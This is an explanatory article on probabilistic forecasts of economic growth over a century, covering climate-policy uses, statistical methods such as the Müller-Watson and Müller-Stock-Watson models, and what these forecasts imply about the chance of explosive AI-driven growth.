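# Probabilistic forecasts of economic growth over a century, and the room they leave for explosive growth from AI

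## What a hundred-year growth forecast is and who needs one

A long-run growth forecast is an estimate of how much richer or poorer people will be many decades from now. Economists usually forecast GDP per capita, which is the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Most of these forecasts cover the next few years or decades. A few economists have made forecasts to 2100 and even 2300, with probabilities for different outcomes, mainly to inform climate policy. Their distributions also bear on how likely AI is to make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year.

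### Average growth and compounding

Forecasters summarize a century of growth by its average rate, the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total change. Because growth compounds, small differences in this rate become very large differences in income. After a century of growth at 1 percent a year, income per person is about 2.7 times its starting level. At 2 percent it is 7.2 times, and at 3 percent about 19 times.

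Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, put GDP per capita in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at $4,600 in 1900 and $41,500 in 2017, a ninefold rise at about 1.9 percent a year. The median country in their data grew slightly faster, at 2.1 percent a year, which would compound to a twelvefold rise over 118 years.

Very different growth paths can have nearly the same average rate. A country that stagnates for fifty years and then grows at 4 percent a year for fifty more ends up about where a century of steady 2 percent growth would have taken it.

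### Distributions and scenarios

Nobody knows the average growth rate of the coming century, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many values. The result is a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to every possible outcome based on a model and data or an expert's judgment. In a simple example, the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a review of how the US government puts a price on carbon emissions, used world growth between 1950 and 2010 to forecast the average growth of GDP per capita from 2010 to 2100. The mean was 2.1 percent a year, and 90 percent of the probability lay between 0.6 and 3.6 percent.

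That range is a 90 percent prediction interval. If the remaining 10 percent splits evenly between the two sides, there is one chance in twenty that growth is below 0.6 percent (the 5th percentile) and one in twenty that it is above 3.6 percent (the 95th). The regions far from the middle are called the tails. The interval is symmetric in growth rates, but compounding makes the upper side much wider in income. Over ninety years, growth of 0.6 percent makes people 1.7 times as rich, 2.1 percent makes them 6.5 times as rich, and 3.6 percent makes them 24 times as rich.

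All of these probabilities depend on the committee's assumption that growth will keep behaving as it did in the sample, which the committee called a very strong assumption over such a long horizon. The one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 3.6 percent does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

A scenario, by contrast, is an internally consistent description of one possible future, given certain starting conditions and assumptions about how the economy works. A planner can use a scenario with 3 percent growth to work out what would follow from that growth, but not how likely it is. Several scenarios together don't form a prediction interval either, because the highest could be at the 70th percentile of possible outcomes or the 99.9th.

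### Growth and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value today of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Greenstone, an economist who co-led the US government's Interagency Working Group on the social cost of carbon in 2009 and 2010, writes in *Comments and Discussion* that by 2017 US agencies had applied it to more than eighty regulations with gross benefits of over a trillion dollars. The Obama administration used $51 a tonne. The Trump administration cut this to between $1 and $8 by counting only damage inside the United States and discounting the future more heavily, and the Biden administration returned to $51 as an interim value.

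*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation in four steps. Analysts project emissions from projections of population and income, use a climate model to turn the emissions into temperatures, and use a damage function to turn the temperatures into economic losses. They then discount those losses to their present value. They run all four steps twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide, and divide the difference in discounted losses by the number of tonnes in the pulse. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long, they have to follow the losses for two or three hundred years.

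Economic growth enters this chain in three places, the first of which is emissions. All else equal, richer people emit more, although faster growth may bring cleaner technology sooner.

Growth also raises the damages from climate change, because a bigger economy has more to lose and analysts usually put a higher money value on a risk to life where incomes are higher. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the other agencies in the working group (EPA 2010) ran several growth paths through three models at a fixed discount rate of 3 percent. In one of the models, DICE, the estimated damages were about $36 per tonne of carbon dioxide on the path with the largest world economy in 2100. They were $22 on the path with the smallest, even though its emissions that year were nearly twice as high.

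The third place is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future losses. The usual way to link it to growth is a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + η · g

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the discount on people's welfare merely because they live later. Many climate economists set it at or near zero. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Values between 1 and 4 are typical. The product η · g reflects the idea that losing a dollar matters less to richer descendants, so faster growth justifies heavier discounting.

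The National Academies worked through an example with three equally likely growth rates, 1.0, 2.2 and 3.3 percent a year, and with δ at 1.1 percent and η at 0.88. The resulting discount rates are 2, 3 and 4 percent. The table extends the example to a loss one hundred years away.

| Growth per person | Income after 100 years | Discount rate | Value today of a fixed $1 loss | Value today of a loss that is $1 at today's income and grows with income |
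|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.7 times | 2% | 14 cents | 37 cents |
| 2.2% | 8.8 times | 3% | 5 cents | 46 cents |
| 3.3% | 26 times | 4% | 2 cents | 51 cents |

If damages grow in step with income, the second and third effects of growth nearly cancel here. With η at exactly 1 they cancel completely, and only δ matters. With η at 2 the last column would be 13 cents, 4 cents and less than 2 cents, and the slow-growth future would dominate the total. So for values of η above 1, which cover most of the usual range, the lower tail matters most to a climate economist. On these assumptions, a future of extremely fast growth adds little to the social cost of carbon, because the people in it are so rich that their losses get almost no weight today.

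The example also shows why valuing a distant loss requires the spread of possible growth rates as well as a best guess. Averaged over the three futures, a fixed $1 loss in a hundred years is worth about 7 cents today, compared with 5 cents at the middle discount rate. The slow-growth future raises the average, and its effect increases the further away the loss is. In the committee's calculation, the single discount rate that would produce the same average falls from 3.0 percent at the start to 2.4 percent after 280 years.

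Ramsey's g refers to consumption growth, but forecasters project output growth. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, argue that the committee conflated the two and that climate change creates a growing gap between them. Subtracting climate damages generally lowers the discount rate and raises the social cost of carbon. Their objection concerns only how a growth forecast is used.

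### What came before: scenarios without probabilities

The working group based its 2010 estimates on five scenarios from the Energy Modeling Forum, a modelling exercise at Stanford. Four assumed no new climate policy, and the fifth assumed the world would stabilise greenhouse gases. Across the five, world GDP in 2100 ranged from $268 trillion to $397 trillion in 2005 dollars. GDP per person therefore grew by about 1.5 to 2.0 percent a year over the century, a much narrower range than the 0.6 to 3.6 percent in the committee's later example.

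EPA and its partner agencies considered giving the scenarios formal probabilities, but found this hard to do rigorously because there was so little information on how likely the various futures were. They instead averaged the results with equal weights, in effect giving each scenario a 20 percent chance. They also used constant discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent in every scenario, so growth had no influence on discounting.

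The scenarios stopped in 2100, but the calculation had to run to 2300, so the agencies assumed that the growth rate of GDP per capita would fall in a straight line from its level in 2100 to zero in 2300. An economy growing at 2 percent in 2100 would be about seven times as rich by 2300 under this assumption, and more than fifty times as rich if it kept growing at 2 percent. The National Academies noted that the working group had offered no justification for the assumption or for the equal weights.

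Climate researchers have since moved to another set of five scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Each combines a storyline about the world's development with figures for population, education, urbanisation and GDP up to 2100. The pathways have no probabilities attached, and their creators have warned against using them as if they did. Rennert and colleagues observe that modellers often treat the gap between the highest and lowest pathways as a measure of uncertainty anyway. Extending the pathways beyond 2100 raises the same problem as before. One research group, for example, holds the growth rate of GDP per capita at its 2100 level for two more centuries, a very different assumption from letting it fall to zero.

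Collecting more scenarios does not help much. The National Academies looked at 263 baseline scenarios in the library of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. GDP growth to 2100 ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 percent a year, and all but three fell between 1.2 and 2.4 percent. A representative set of historical growth rates would cover a significantly wider range. The library also has many scenarios from some models and only one or two from others, so the share of scenarios with a given growth rate is not the probability of that rate.

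In 2017, the committee recommended that forecasters first use a suitable statistical technique to estimate a probability distribution for the average growth of world GDP per capita. They should then ask economists whether and how to modify it, particularly for the years after 2100. This second step is called expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. A method based on past data assumes that the future will be like the past, and it cannot detect any swing in growth that lasts longer than the record. The committee saw elicitation as the only practical way to relax that assumption.

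Müller, Stock and Watson built a statistical model of growth in 113 countries. Researchers surveyed economists in 2018 about growth to 2100, and the research institute Resources for the Future later interviewed growth economists about the period up to 2300. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the five scenarios with probabilistic projections that combine the statistical model with the interviews.

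### Explosive growth

Explosive growth means that gross world product, the total yearly output of all countries, grows by more than 30 percent a year. That is roughly ten times the recent rate and would double world output in less than three years.

A forecast distribution for the next century does not directly give the chance of explosive growth, because the forecasts are for output per person, while explosive growth is defined by total output. The difference is small as long as the human population changes slowly. If the population grows by 1 percent in a year, total growth of 30 percent still means growth of 28.7 percent per person.

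Averaging over the century matters far more, because it can conceal a short burst of explosive growth. If output per person grows at 2 percent for ninety-nine years and at 30 percent for one, the average is about 2.25 percent, close to the middle of the committee's distribution. With ten years at 30 percent and ninety at 2 percent, people end up 82 times as rich, yet the average is only 4.5 percent. A century of steady 4.5 percent growth would give the same average without a single explosive year. With thirty years at 30 percent and seventy at 2 percent, income rises about ten-thousandfold and the average reaches 9.7 percent, far outside the committee's interval. Deriving a probability of explosive growth from a distribution of century-long averages therefore requires assumptions about how long the burst lasts and what growth is like before and after it.

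## Statistical forecasts from a single growth series

The simplest way to get a predictive distribution for growth is to take one historical series, such as US GDP per capita, and estimate how far its future average could differ from its past average. But 118 years of data contain only one full century, so a forecaster cannot compare many past hundred-year averages and has to base the estimate on shorter movements within the record.

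In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) use a technique for this that they first published in 2008. The National Academies suggested this technique for the statistical step. Müller and colleagues built their 113-country model on it, and researchers have compared its results with the 2018 survey.

### Keeping only the slow movements

The first step is to separate slow changes in growth from fast ones. Müller and Watson take the average growth rate over the sample and then regress growth on a set of cosine waves. The first wave falls from its peak to its trough over the whole sample, so its coefficient shows whether growth was higher early or late. The second wave completes one full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. If x_t is growth in year t and T is the number of years, the coefficient on wave j is very nearly

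X_j = (1/T) · Σ √2 · cos(jπ(t − ½)/T) · x_t

For US data from 1947 to 2014, the analysis keeps the first 12 coefficients and discards the rest, which mostly reflect recessions, recoveries and measurement error. These short-run movements contain little reliable information about growth over a century, and a model fitted to them can give misleading long-run forecasts.

The number of coefficients worth keeping depends on the length of the record. In a record of T years, wave j takes 2T/j years to complete a cycle. Müller and colleagues wanted to keep movements longer than about 14 years. With 118 years of data, 2 × 118/14 is just under 17, so they kept 16 coefficients. (They fitted the level of GDP per capita instead of its growth rate, so their 16 are for a straight-line trend and 15 waves.) Monthly data would not help, because a 118-year record contains the same few 15-year swings however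 often statisticians measure output. At this cutoff, each additional usable observation requires seven more years of history.

The next step relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many small shocks is approximately normally distributed even if the shocks are not. The coefficients and the future growth rate being forecast are all weighted averages over many years, so Müller and Watson treat them as jointly normal. Standard formulas then give the distribution of future average growth, conditional on the past coefficients.

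The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility of growth from the same few coefficients. The forecast therefore follows a Student t distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution. With 16 coefficients, a 90 percent interval is about 6 percent wider than it would be if the volatility were known.

These formulas need one more input, the relationship between past coefficients and future growth, which depends on how persistent changes in growth are.

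### Growth around a fixed mean

Suppose first that growth varies around a mean that never changes. The best forecast is then the past average, and its standard error is

σ · √(1/h + 1/T)

where h is the number of years in the forecast period. σ is the long-run standard deviation of growth. It equals the ordinary standard deviation of yearly growth if each year is independent of the last, and it is larger if good years tend to follow good years.

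If we assume σ is 3 percentage points, the standard error of a 100-year forecast from 118 years of data is 3 × √(1/100 + 1/118), or about 0.41 points. Luck over the coming century contributes 0.30 points and uncertainty about the true mean contributes 0.28, which combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If past growth averaged 2 percent, the 90 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 percent, which would make people between 3.6 and 14 times as rich after a century.

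A longer horizon makes this interval narrower, because good and bad years have more time to cancel. At 200 years the standard error is 0.35 points. It cannot fall below 0.28, because a longer horizon does not improve the estimate of the mean.

The assumed 3 points is close to the 2.6 points that Müller and Watson estimate for the United States since 1947. For 1901 to 1946, a period with two world wars and the Great Depression, they estimate 8.5 points.

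### A mean that drifts

Now suppose that the mean itself moves a little each year, by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Over a century it typically moves by one point. The yearly noise around the mean is still 3 points, so it still contributes 0.30 points to the standard error. But old data are now less informative about today's mean, so uncertainty about it rises from 0.28 to 0.54 points. Uncertainty about the mean's future path contributes 0.58 points. Together, the three sources give a standard error of 0.85 points, about twice as large as before, and a 90 percent interval from roughly 0.6 to 3.4 percent. At those growth rates, people would be between 1.8 and 28 times as rich after a century.

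The table repeats this calculation for other step sizes and horizons, assuming the forecaster has 118 years of data and knows the size of both the steps and the noise.

| Typical yearly step in the mean | Standard error, 25-year forecast | 100-year forecast | 200-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 points | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 points | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
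| 0.2 points | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Steps of this size are realistic. Müller and Watson modelled one set of simulations on US labour productivity, which grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year after the war, with decade-long swings of about one percentage point in either direction. They chose shifts in the mean that correspond to yearly steps of roughly 0.05 percentage points in one version and 0.14 in another.

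Such steps are also very hard to detect. When growth varies by 3 points a year, a drift of 0.1 points a year hardly shows, even in a century of data. Müller and Watson found that this combination of strong noise and a slowly drifting mean was among the hardest cases for their intervals, because the noise hides the long-run uncertainty.

### From a fixed mean to a random walk

Müller and Watson average over many possible degrees of persistence in growth, because the data cannot determine which is right. They describe persistence with a number, d. At d = 0, the mean growth rate is fixed. At d = 1, growth follows a random walk, so a change in the growth rate never fades. Between 0 and 1, a change fades very slowly. If d is negative, slow growth tends to be followed by faster growth, which moves output back towards its old trend.

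For US GDP per capita since 1947, values of d from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well. Values above 0.6 make the data at most about a twentieth as likely as a fixed mean does. To get their Bayesian interval, Müller and Watson start with equal weight on every value from −0.4 to 1, adjust the weights according to fit, and average the resulting forecasts.

They worried that d alone might not capture every kind of persistence, so they also considered a broader family of models:

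S(ω) ∝ (1/(ω² + c²))^d + b²

S(ω) is the strength of movements in growth at frequency ω, with slow movements at low frequencies. A positive b adds ordinary noise to the persistent part, and a positive c gradually pulls the persistent part back towards a fixed level. Müller and Watson widened the Bayesian interval until it would contain the outcome at least 90 percent of the time for every combination of b, c and d that they allowed. Their 90 percent intervals for US growth per person, in percent a year, are as follows.

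| Years ahead | Bayesian, data from 1947 | Enlarged, data from 1947 | Bayesian, data from 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 | −1.4 to 6.2 |
| 25 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| 75 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

The Bayesian intervals narrow with the horizon, as they would if mean growth were fixed. The enlarged intervals widen after 25 years, mostly on the lower side. The sample ended with a decade of slow growth, which could last if growth is very persistent. At 75 years, the enlarged interval includes futures in which Americans are half as rich as in 2014 and others in which they are more than ten times as rich. The longer record gives wider Bayesian intervals because growth was more volatile before 1947.

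In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts growth over 75 years to judge the finances of Social Security, had published an 80 percent interval that roughly matched Müller and Watson's Bayesian one of 1.3 to 2.5 percent. Müller and Watson think the match is partly a coincidence, because two errors in the budget office's method offset each other. The office treated its estimates of the mean and the volatility as exact, which made its interval too narrow. It also ruled out any tendency for output to return to trend, which made the interval too wide.

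There are too few non-overlapping 75-year periods to check such forecasts directly, so Müller and Watson tested the method on daily financial data, repeatedly using 260 days to forecast the average over the next 130. For stock returns, which have little persistence, 90 percent intervals built on a fixed mean contained the outcome 88 percent of the time. For the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which is highly persistent, the same intervals contained it only 24 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the Bayesian intervals and 85 percent for the enlarged ones. A wrong assumption about persistence can make forecast intervals far too narrow, although US growth looks much less persistent than interest rates.

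### Countries catching up with a frontier

World growth depends on poor countries as well as rich ones, and poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that already exists. Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Less Than 2 °C Warming by 2100 Unlikely*, built a simple model around this idea to forecast carbon emissions. They used data on 152 countries from 1960 to 2010 and took the United States as the world's technological frontier. If F is the logarithm of US GDP per capita and G the logarithm of another country's, the model is

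F_t = F_(t−1) + γ + (an extra term up to 1973) + a random shock

F_t − G_t = φ · (F_(t−1) − G_(t−1)) + a random shock

In the first equation, US income grows at a constant average rate, γ, with random deviations. The extra term gives the years up to 1973 a separate growth rate, because the fast growth of that period did not last. In the second equation, φ is the fraction of a country's gap with the United States that remains after a year. At φ = 0.98 the gap halves in about 34 years, and at φ = 1 it has no tendency to close. Each country has its own φ between 0 and 1, and the estimates for countries with poor data also draw on data from the others.

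Raftery and colleagues expect world GDP per capita to grow by about 1.8 percent a year to 2100. Many developing countries showed little or no sign of catching up between 1960 and 2010, so their model projects slower growth for these countries than the usual climate scenarios do. Half of the model's uncertainty about emissions in 2100 comes from GDP per capita, and only 2 percent comes from population.

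Raftery and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1980, 1990 and 2000 and comparing its forecasts of emissions with what happened by 2010. The surge in emissions after 2000, largely from China's growth, was well above the median forecast but inside the 90 percent interval in all three tests. These tests cover at most 30 years, while the forecast covers 90. The researchers therefore describe their results as projections that assume the general range of trends of the past 50 years will continue.

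The model again treats growth at the frontier as having a fixed mean. It allows for one change in average US growth, in 1973, and none in the next 90 years. If a shift like that can happen once in a 50-year sample, a forecast to 2100 should probably leave room for another, in either direction.

In 2000, the economist Robert Lucas had given a different account of how countries catch up. In his model, a leading country grows steadily, while each of the others stagnates until it starts to grow at a random date. It then grows faster than the leader, especially if it is far behind, and slows to the leader's rate as the gap closes.

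Startz (2020), in *The next hundred years of growth and convergence*, estimated a model of this kind in which each country can switch in and out of catching up. Startz, also a co-author of the 2017 paper, forecasts world growth of 2.6 percent a year per person over the next century, which would make the average person 13 times as rich, compared with 6 times at 1.8 percent. Most of the extra growth comes from countries catching up, and much of that comes from projecting the recent growth of China and India forward. Choosing between the two forecasts therefore depends largely on whether recent decades are a better guide to catching up than the whole period since 1960.

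Catching up can raise world growth only by a limited amount. If the frontier is four times as rich as the world average, closing the whole gap in a century adds about 1.4 percentage points to annual world growth during that century and nothing afterwards. Any growth beyond this has to come from the frontier.

### Growth that slows as countries get richer

Burgess and colleagues (2023), in *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*, are more pessimistic. They describe a pattern in which a region's growth first speeds up as it gets richer and then slows down, and they project it forward with a simple differential equation. *The ecology of economic growth* traces this type of model to the ecologist David Tilman, who needed forecasts of income to predict demand for food. Tilman and colleagues grouped countries by income and fitted a curve of the form

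growth rate = a + b · ln(y) + c · (ln(y))²

where y is GDP per capita. When c is negative, the curve rises to a peak and then falls. Tilman drew on the economist William Baumol, who argued that rich societies spend more and more of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly.

Burgess and colleagues project slow growth for the rest of the century, with poor regions catching up only slowly. Their results resemble the "Inequality" Shared Socioeconomic Pathway. Researchers usually treat that pathway as a bad outcome, but Burgess and colleagues think it could be a best case. International Futures, a much larger simulation model that also includes the rise and fall of growth, gives a similar outlook.

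The equation has a good record over short periods. Burgess and colleagues found that it would have predicted growth in the 2010s more accurately than the International Monetary Fund's short-term forecasts, though both were too optimistic about the poorest countries. Run from 1980 onwards, it would also have given consistent projections for 2100, but nobody can yet check whether those projections are right.

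The curve is best supported for poorer regions, which are moving into incomes that richer regions have already passed through. The richest regions are moving into incomes that no region has had before, so their forecasts extend the curve past the data. If a future technology let machines do the slow-growing services, Baumol's reason for the slowdown would no longer apply, and a curve fitted to past incomes cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

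### Changes with no precedent in the sample

All of these models can estimate how much growth varies, provided it varies in ways already present in the sample. Müller and Watson's method does this fairly well even when average growth shifts abruptly. In the simulations based on labour productivity, their enlarged 90 percent intervals contained the outcome between 90 and 94 percent of the time. But they accept that a large enough break after the sample ends can make any forecasting method fail.

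They give the postwar fall in US economic volatility as an example of a large change that did happen. In 1946, a forecaster with US data from 1901 onwards and a fixed-mean model would have given a 67 percent interval of 0.1 to 3.7 percent for average growth over the next 46 years. Growth turned out to be 2.1 percent, near the middle. With the lower postwar volatility, the interval would have been only 1.3 to 2.4 percent, but the forecaster could not have predicted the fall in volatility from the data. Had volatility risen instead, the original interval would have been too narrow.

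The normal approximation has a similar limit, because it requires that no single shock has a large effect on average growth over the whole period. Müller and Watson note that rare catastrophes could break this condition, but only if they substantially changed average growth over a long horizon. Several decades of explosive growth would also change the average enough to break it.

The far tails are even less reliable. Sixteen observations can give a rough estimate of the 95th percentile, but they provide almost no information about the 99.9th, which depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

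Raftery and colleagues' model shows that assuming a constant γ can exclude extreme growth even when the forecasters' starting beliefs do not. Before looking at the data, they treated every value of γ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Because γ is measured in logarithms, the top of that range is growth of about 170 percent a year, far above the threshold for explosive growth. The US record after 1973 then rules out nearly all of the range. This constrains the forecast only because the model applies the same γ to the years after 2010, so every past year of ordinary growth counts as evidence against extraordinary growth in the future.

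## The Müller, Stock and Watson model of 113 countries

Raftery and colleagues gave the technological frontier a single average growth rate for the whole forecast. Müller and colleagues let this average drift, so growth in the rich countries can stay above or below its long-run mean for generations. They also model 113 countries jointly, so a forecaster can combine the country forecasts into a world figure without assuming that the countries grow independently of one another.

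Müller, Stock and Watson circulated the model as a working paper in December 2019. The journal version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), covers the same number of countries and the same years, and also finds very wide uncertainty about growth over a century. The numbers below are from the 2019 version.

### The data

The model uses yearly GDP per capita from 1900 to 2017. For most countries, the figures from 1950 onwards come from the Penn World Table, a database built on national accounts. Earlier figures come from the Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) explain in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics Appendix* that they rescaled each Maddison series to match the Penn series in the first year that both cover, which keeps Maddison's growth rates but not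 its income levels.

The model includes countries with at least 50 years of data and at least 3 million people in 2017. This rule excluded 69 countries, most of them very small, but also Ukraine, which had only 38 years of data. The remaining 113 had 96 percent of world GDP and 97 percent of world population. Between 36 and 52 countries have data in any given year before 1950, and all 113 do only from 1960. The Maddison database goes back before 1900 for some countries, but Müller and colleagues doubted that the older figures were comparable over time.

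Müller, Stock and Watson kept only movements longer than about 15 years. Even over periods about twice that long, the average growth rates below, in percent a year, differed a good deal.

| Period | OECD | United States | Countries outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1931–1960 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1961–1990 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1991–2017 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Countries' positions relative to one another changed much less. Of the countries in the poorest quarter in 1960–1988, 79 percent were still there in 1989–2017, and the rest had moved up only one quarter. If countries kept moving at these rates, one that started at the bottom would have more than a 75 percent chance of being in the poorer half 280 years later. The gap between rich and poor countries widened. In the early 1950s, a country at the 90th percentile of income was about 12 times as rich as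 one at the 10th. By 2013–2017 it was about 27 times as rich, although the spread had been roughly stable since 1990.

### The global factor

Let y be the logarithm of GDP per capita in country i and year t. The model splits it into two parts:

y_(i,t) = f_t + c_(i,t)

The global factor, f, is the same for every country, and growth in f raises all incomes by the same percentage. The country term, c, is a country's position relative to the global factor. A country with c = −1 has 37 percent of the global factor's income level.

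Two more equations describe how the global factor grows:

f_t − f_(t−1) = m_t + a_t

m_t − μ = ρ · (m_(t−1) − μ) + e_t

Here m is the underlying growth rate, and a is the noise around it. The underlying rate has a long-run mean, μ, and random shocks, e, push it away from that mean. ρ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after a year. At ρ = 0.993, half of a deviation remains after 100 years. If underlying growth is 3 percent today and μ is 2 percent, the expected underlying rate a century from now is 2.5 percent.

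This is a compromise between the fixed mean and the random walk in Müller and Watson's earlier work. A speed-up in growth can last longer than a human lifetime, but the model always forecasts that it will fade.

How much underlying growth can vary depends on its long-run standard deviation, σ_m. If σ_m is 1.1 percentage points and the half-life is 100 years, the typical yearly step in the underlying rate is 0.13 points, close to the larger of the two step sizes in Müller and Watson's simulations of US productivity.

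The equations alone do not fix the level of the factor f, because adding a constant to f and subtracting it from every country term would leave all incomes unchanged. Müller and colleagues want f to represent growth at the frontier, so for the years up to 2017 they assume that the population-weighted average of the OECD countries' terms is zero, give or take about 1 percent of income. They do not impose this assumption on the forecast.

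As a result, the past values of f are almost exactly the OECD average. The other countries' data help to show how countries move relative to the frontier, but the evidence about the frontier's own growth is still one 118-year series.

### The country terms

The equation for a country's position is

c_(i,t) = μ_c + λ_i · g_t + u_(i,t)

where g is a factor that country i shares with the other members of its group, λ measures how closely the country follows the group, and u is the country's own movement. There are 25 groups, which in turn belong to 10 larger groups with factors of their own. The model estimates which countries belong together from their growth histories and uses no information about geography.

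Each u is the sum of two components that fade at different speeds. One might have a half-life of 30 years and the other 300. A country can then catch up quickly with a path that runs parallel to the rich countries' path but stays below it for centuries. Growth economists call this conditional convergence, and they often estimate from regressions that countries close about 2 percent of the gap to such a path each year.

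In the model, every country's expected long-run position is the same, μ_c. The central estimate of μ_c is −0.63, or about 53 percent of the global factor's income level. Poor countries therefore tend to grow faster than the factor and the richest ones slightly slower. Random shocks keep pushing countries apart, so the spread of incomes does not narrow over time. In the accounts of Lucas and Startz, by contrast, inequality between countries shrinks as more of them start to catch up.

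### Bayesian estimation

The model has more than 800 parameters, too many for these data to determine. Müller and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with judgment. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the values they consider plausible for a parameter, and reweight these values by how well they explain the data to get the posterior. The posterior is much narrower than the prior when the data contain plenty of information about the parameter, and similar to it when they contain very little.

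Some parameters differ between countries, such as the speed at which a country returns to μ_c. The model assumes that the values of such a parameter come from a common distribution, and it estimates the shape of that distribution from all the countries together. This pulls the estimates for a country with a short or erratic record towards those for the other countries.

No formula gives the posterior for so many parameters, so Müller and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The computer starts with a guess for every unknown, then redraws them one block at a time, using the distribution that block would have if all the other current values were correct. Each round has 28 of these steps. After enough rounds, combinations of values turn up in proportion to their posterior probability. The computer ran 175,000 rounds and discarded the first 25,000, which might still have depended on the initial guesses.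 The run took about four minutes on a 24-core workstation.

Given any one set of parameter values, future growth has a normal distribution. The forecast combines the distributions from many sets of values, so its tails are fatter than those of a single normal distribution.

### The priors on underlying growth

Müller and colleagues put a flat prior on μ, so every long-run mean is equally likely before they look at the data. Their priors on the movements around this mean are much more restrictive. The half-life of a deviation has a uniform prior between 50 and 150 years. The standard deviation σ_m has a triangular prior between 0.1 and 2 points, with its peak at 1.05.

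They justify the second choice with the historical record. OECD growth averaged 1.9 percent a year, and one standard deviation either side of that gives a range of roughly 0.9 to 2.9 percent. This range covers the OECD and US averages over periods of about a generation.

The table compares these priors with the posteriors. The percentiles of the priors follow from their shapes.

| | 5th percentile | 17th | Median | 84th | 95th |
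|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_m, prior (points) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| σ_m, posterior (points) | 0.42 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Half-life, prior (years) | 55 | 67 | 100 | 134 | 145 |
| Half-life, posterior (years) | 50 | 63 | 96 | 133 | 146 |

A century of data hardly changed either distribution, and a rough calculation with the OECD's four generational averages (1.2, 2.0, 2.9 and 1.4 percent) shows why. Their standard deviation is about 0.8 points. If underlying growth never changed, noise of 3.3 points a year, the model's central estimate, would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.6. With σ_m at its median of 1.13, the expected standard deviation is about 0.8. This fits better, but four observations are too few to distinguish reliably between the two cases.

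The long-run mean, which had a flat prior, is also very uncertain. The central estimate is 1.9 percent a year, and 90 percent of the posterior lies between −0.1 and 3.6 percent. Because deviations from the mean have half-lives of around a century, the 118 years of data may cover little more than one long deviation. Even if economists knew the underlying growth rate in every past year, the average of those rates would typically differ from the long-run mean by about a percentage point.

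These assumptions account for most of the forecast's width. The 67 percent interval for the global factor's average growth over the next century is 0.9 to 2.7 percent, which implies a standard error of about 0.92 points. Yearly noise alone would give a standard error of 0.33 points over a hundred years, which is only about an eighth of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from uncertainty about where underlying growth is now, how it will move and what mean it will return to. All three depend on σ_m, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that other forecasters might reasonably choose a different prior for it.

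They consider it a strength of the model that its forecast for 113 countries depends largely on this one number. The prior gives no probability to underlying growth varying by more than 2 points, so a reader who thinks it could vary more cannot rely on the data to correct the forecast.

### Slow convergence and country groups

The data are more informative about the country terms. Before seeing the data, Müller and colleagues put the median half-life of a country's own movements at 290 years. Across all countries, the posterior median for the whole country term is 233 years, and 90 percent of the pooled distribution lies between 78 and 502 years. With a half-life of 233 years, a country whose income is a tenth of its long-run position can expect to reach only about a third of that position after 233 years.

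Half-lives vary widely between countries. The shortest is Liberia's, at 70 years. The half-life is about 138 years for Russia, 185 for Singapore, 222 for China, 413 for the United States and 461 for Australia. OECD countries generally have longer half-lives than other countries, partly because countries have to become rich and stay rich to belong to the group.

Countries that started out poor also tend to have larger shocks, so a short half-life does not mean that a country is likely to catch up smoothly. Over 50 years, a movement of one standard deviation would multiply or divide Liberia's income relative to the global factor by 3.8, compared with 1.4 for Australia.

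Growth in different countries is closely related over long periods, mostly because the countries share the global factor. The average correlation between two countries' 50-year changes in log income is 0.59. Removing the global factor lowers it to 0.08, but some pairs remain highly correlated, such as France and the Netherlands at 0.90.

Müller and colleagues drew a network that links two countries whenever this remaining correlation is above 0.25. Only 11 percent of pairs qualify. The links form six separate groups of three or more countries:

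- Asian countries that grew rapidly between 1960 and 1990
- Asian countries whose rapid growth came later, together with Panama
- former members of the Soviet bloc
- countries with Anglo-Saxon origins
- ten European countries
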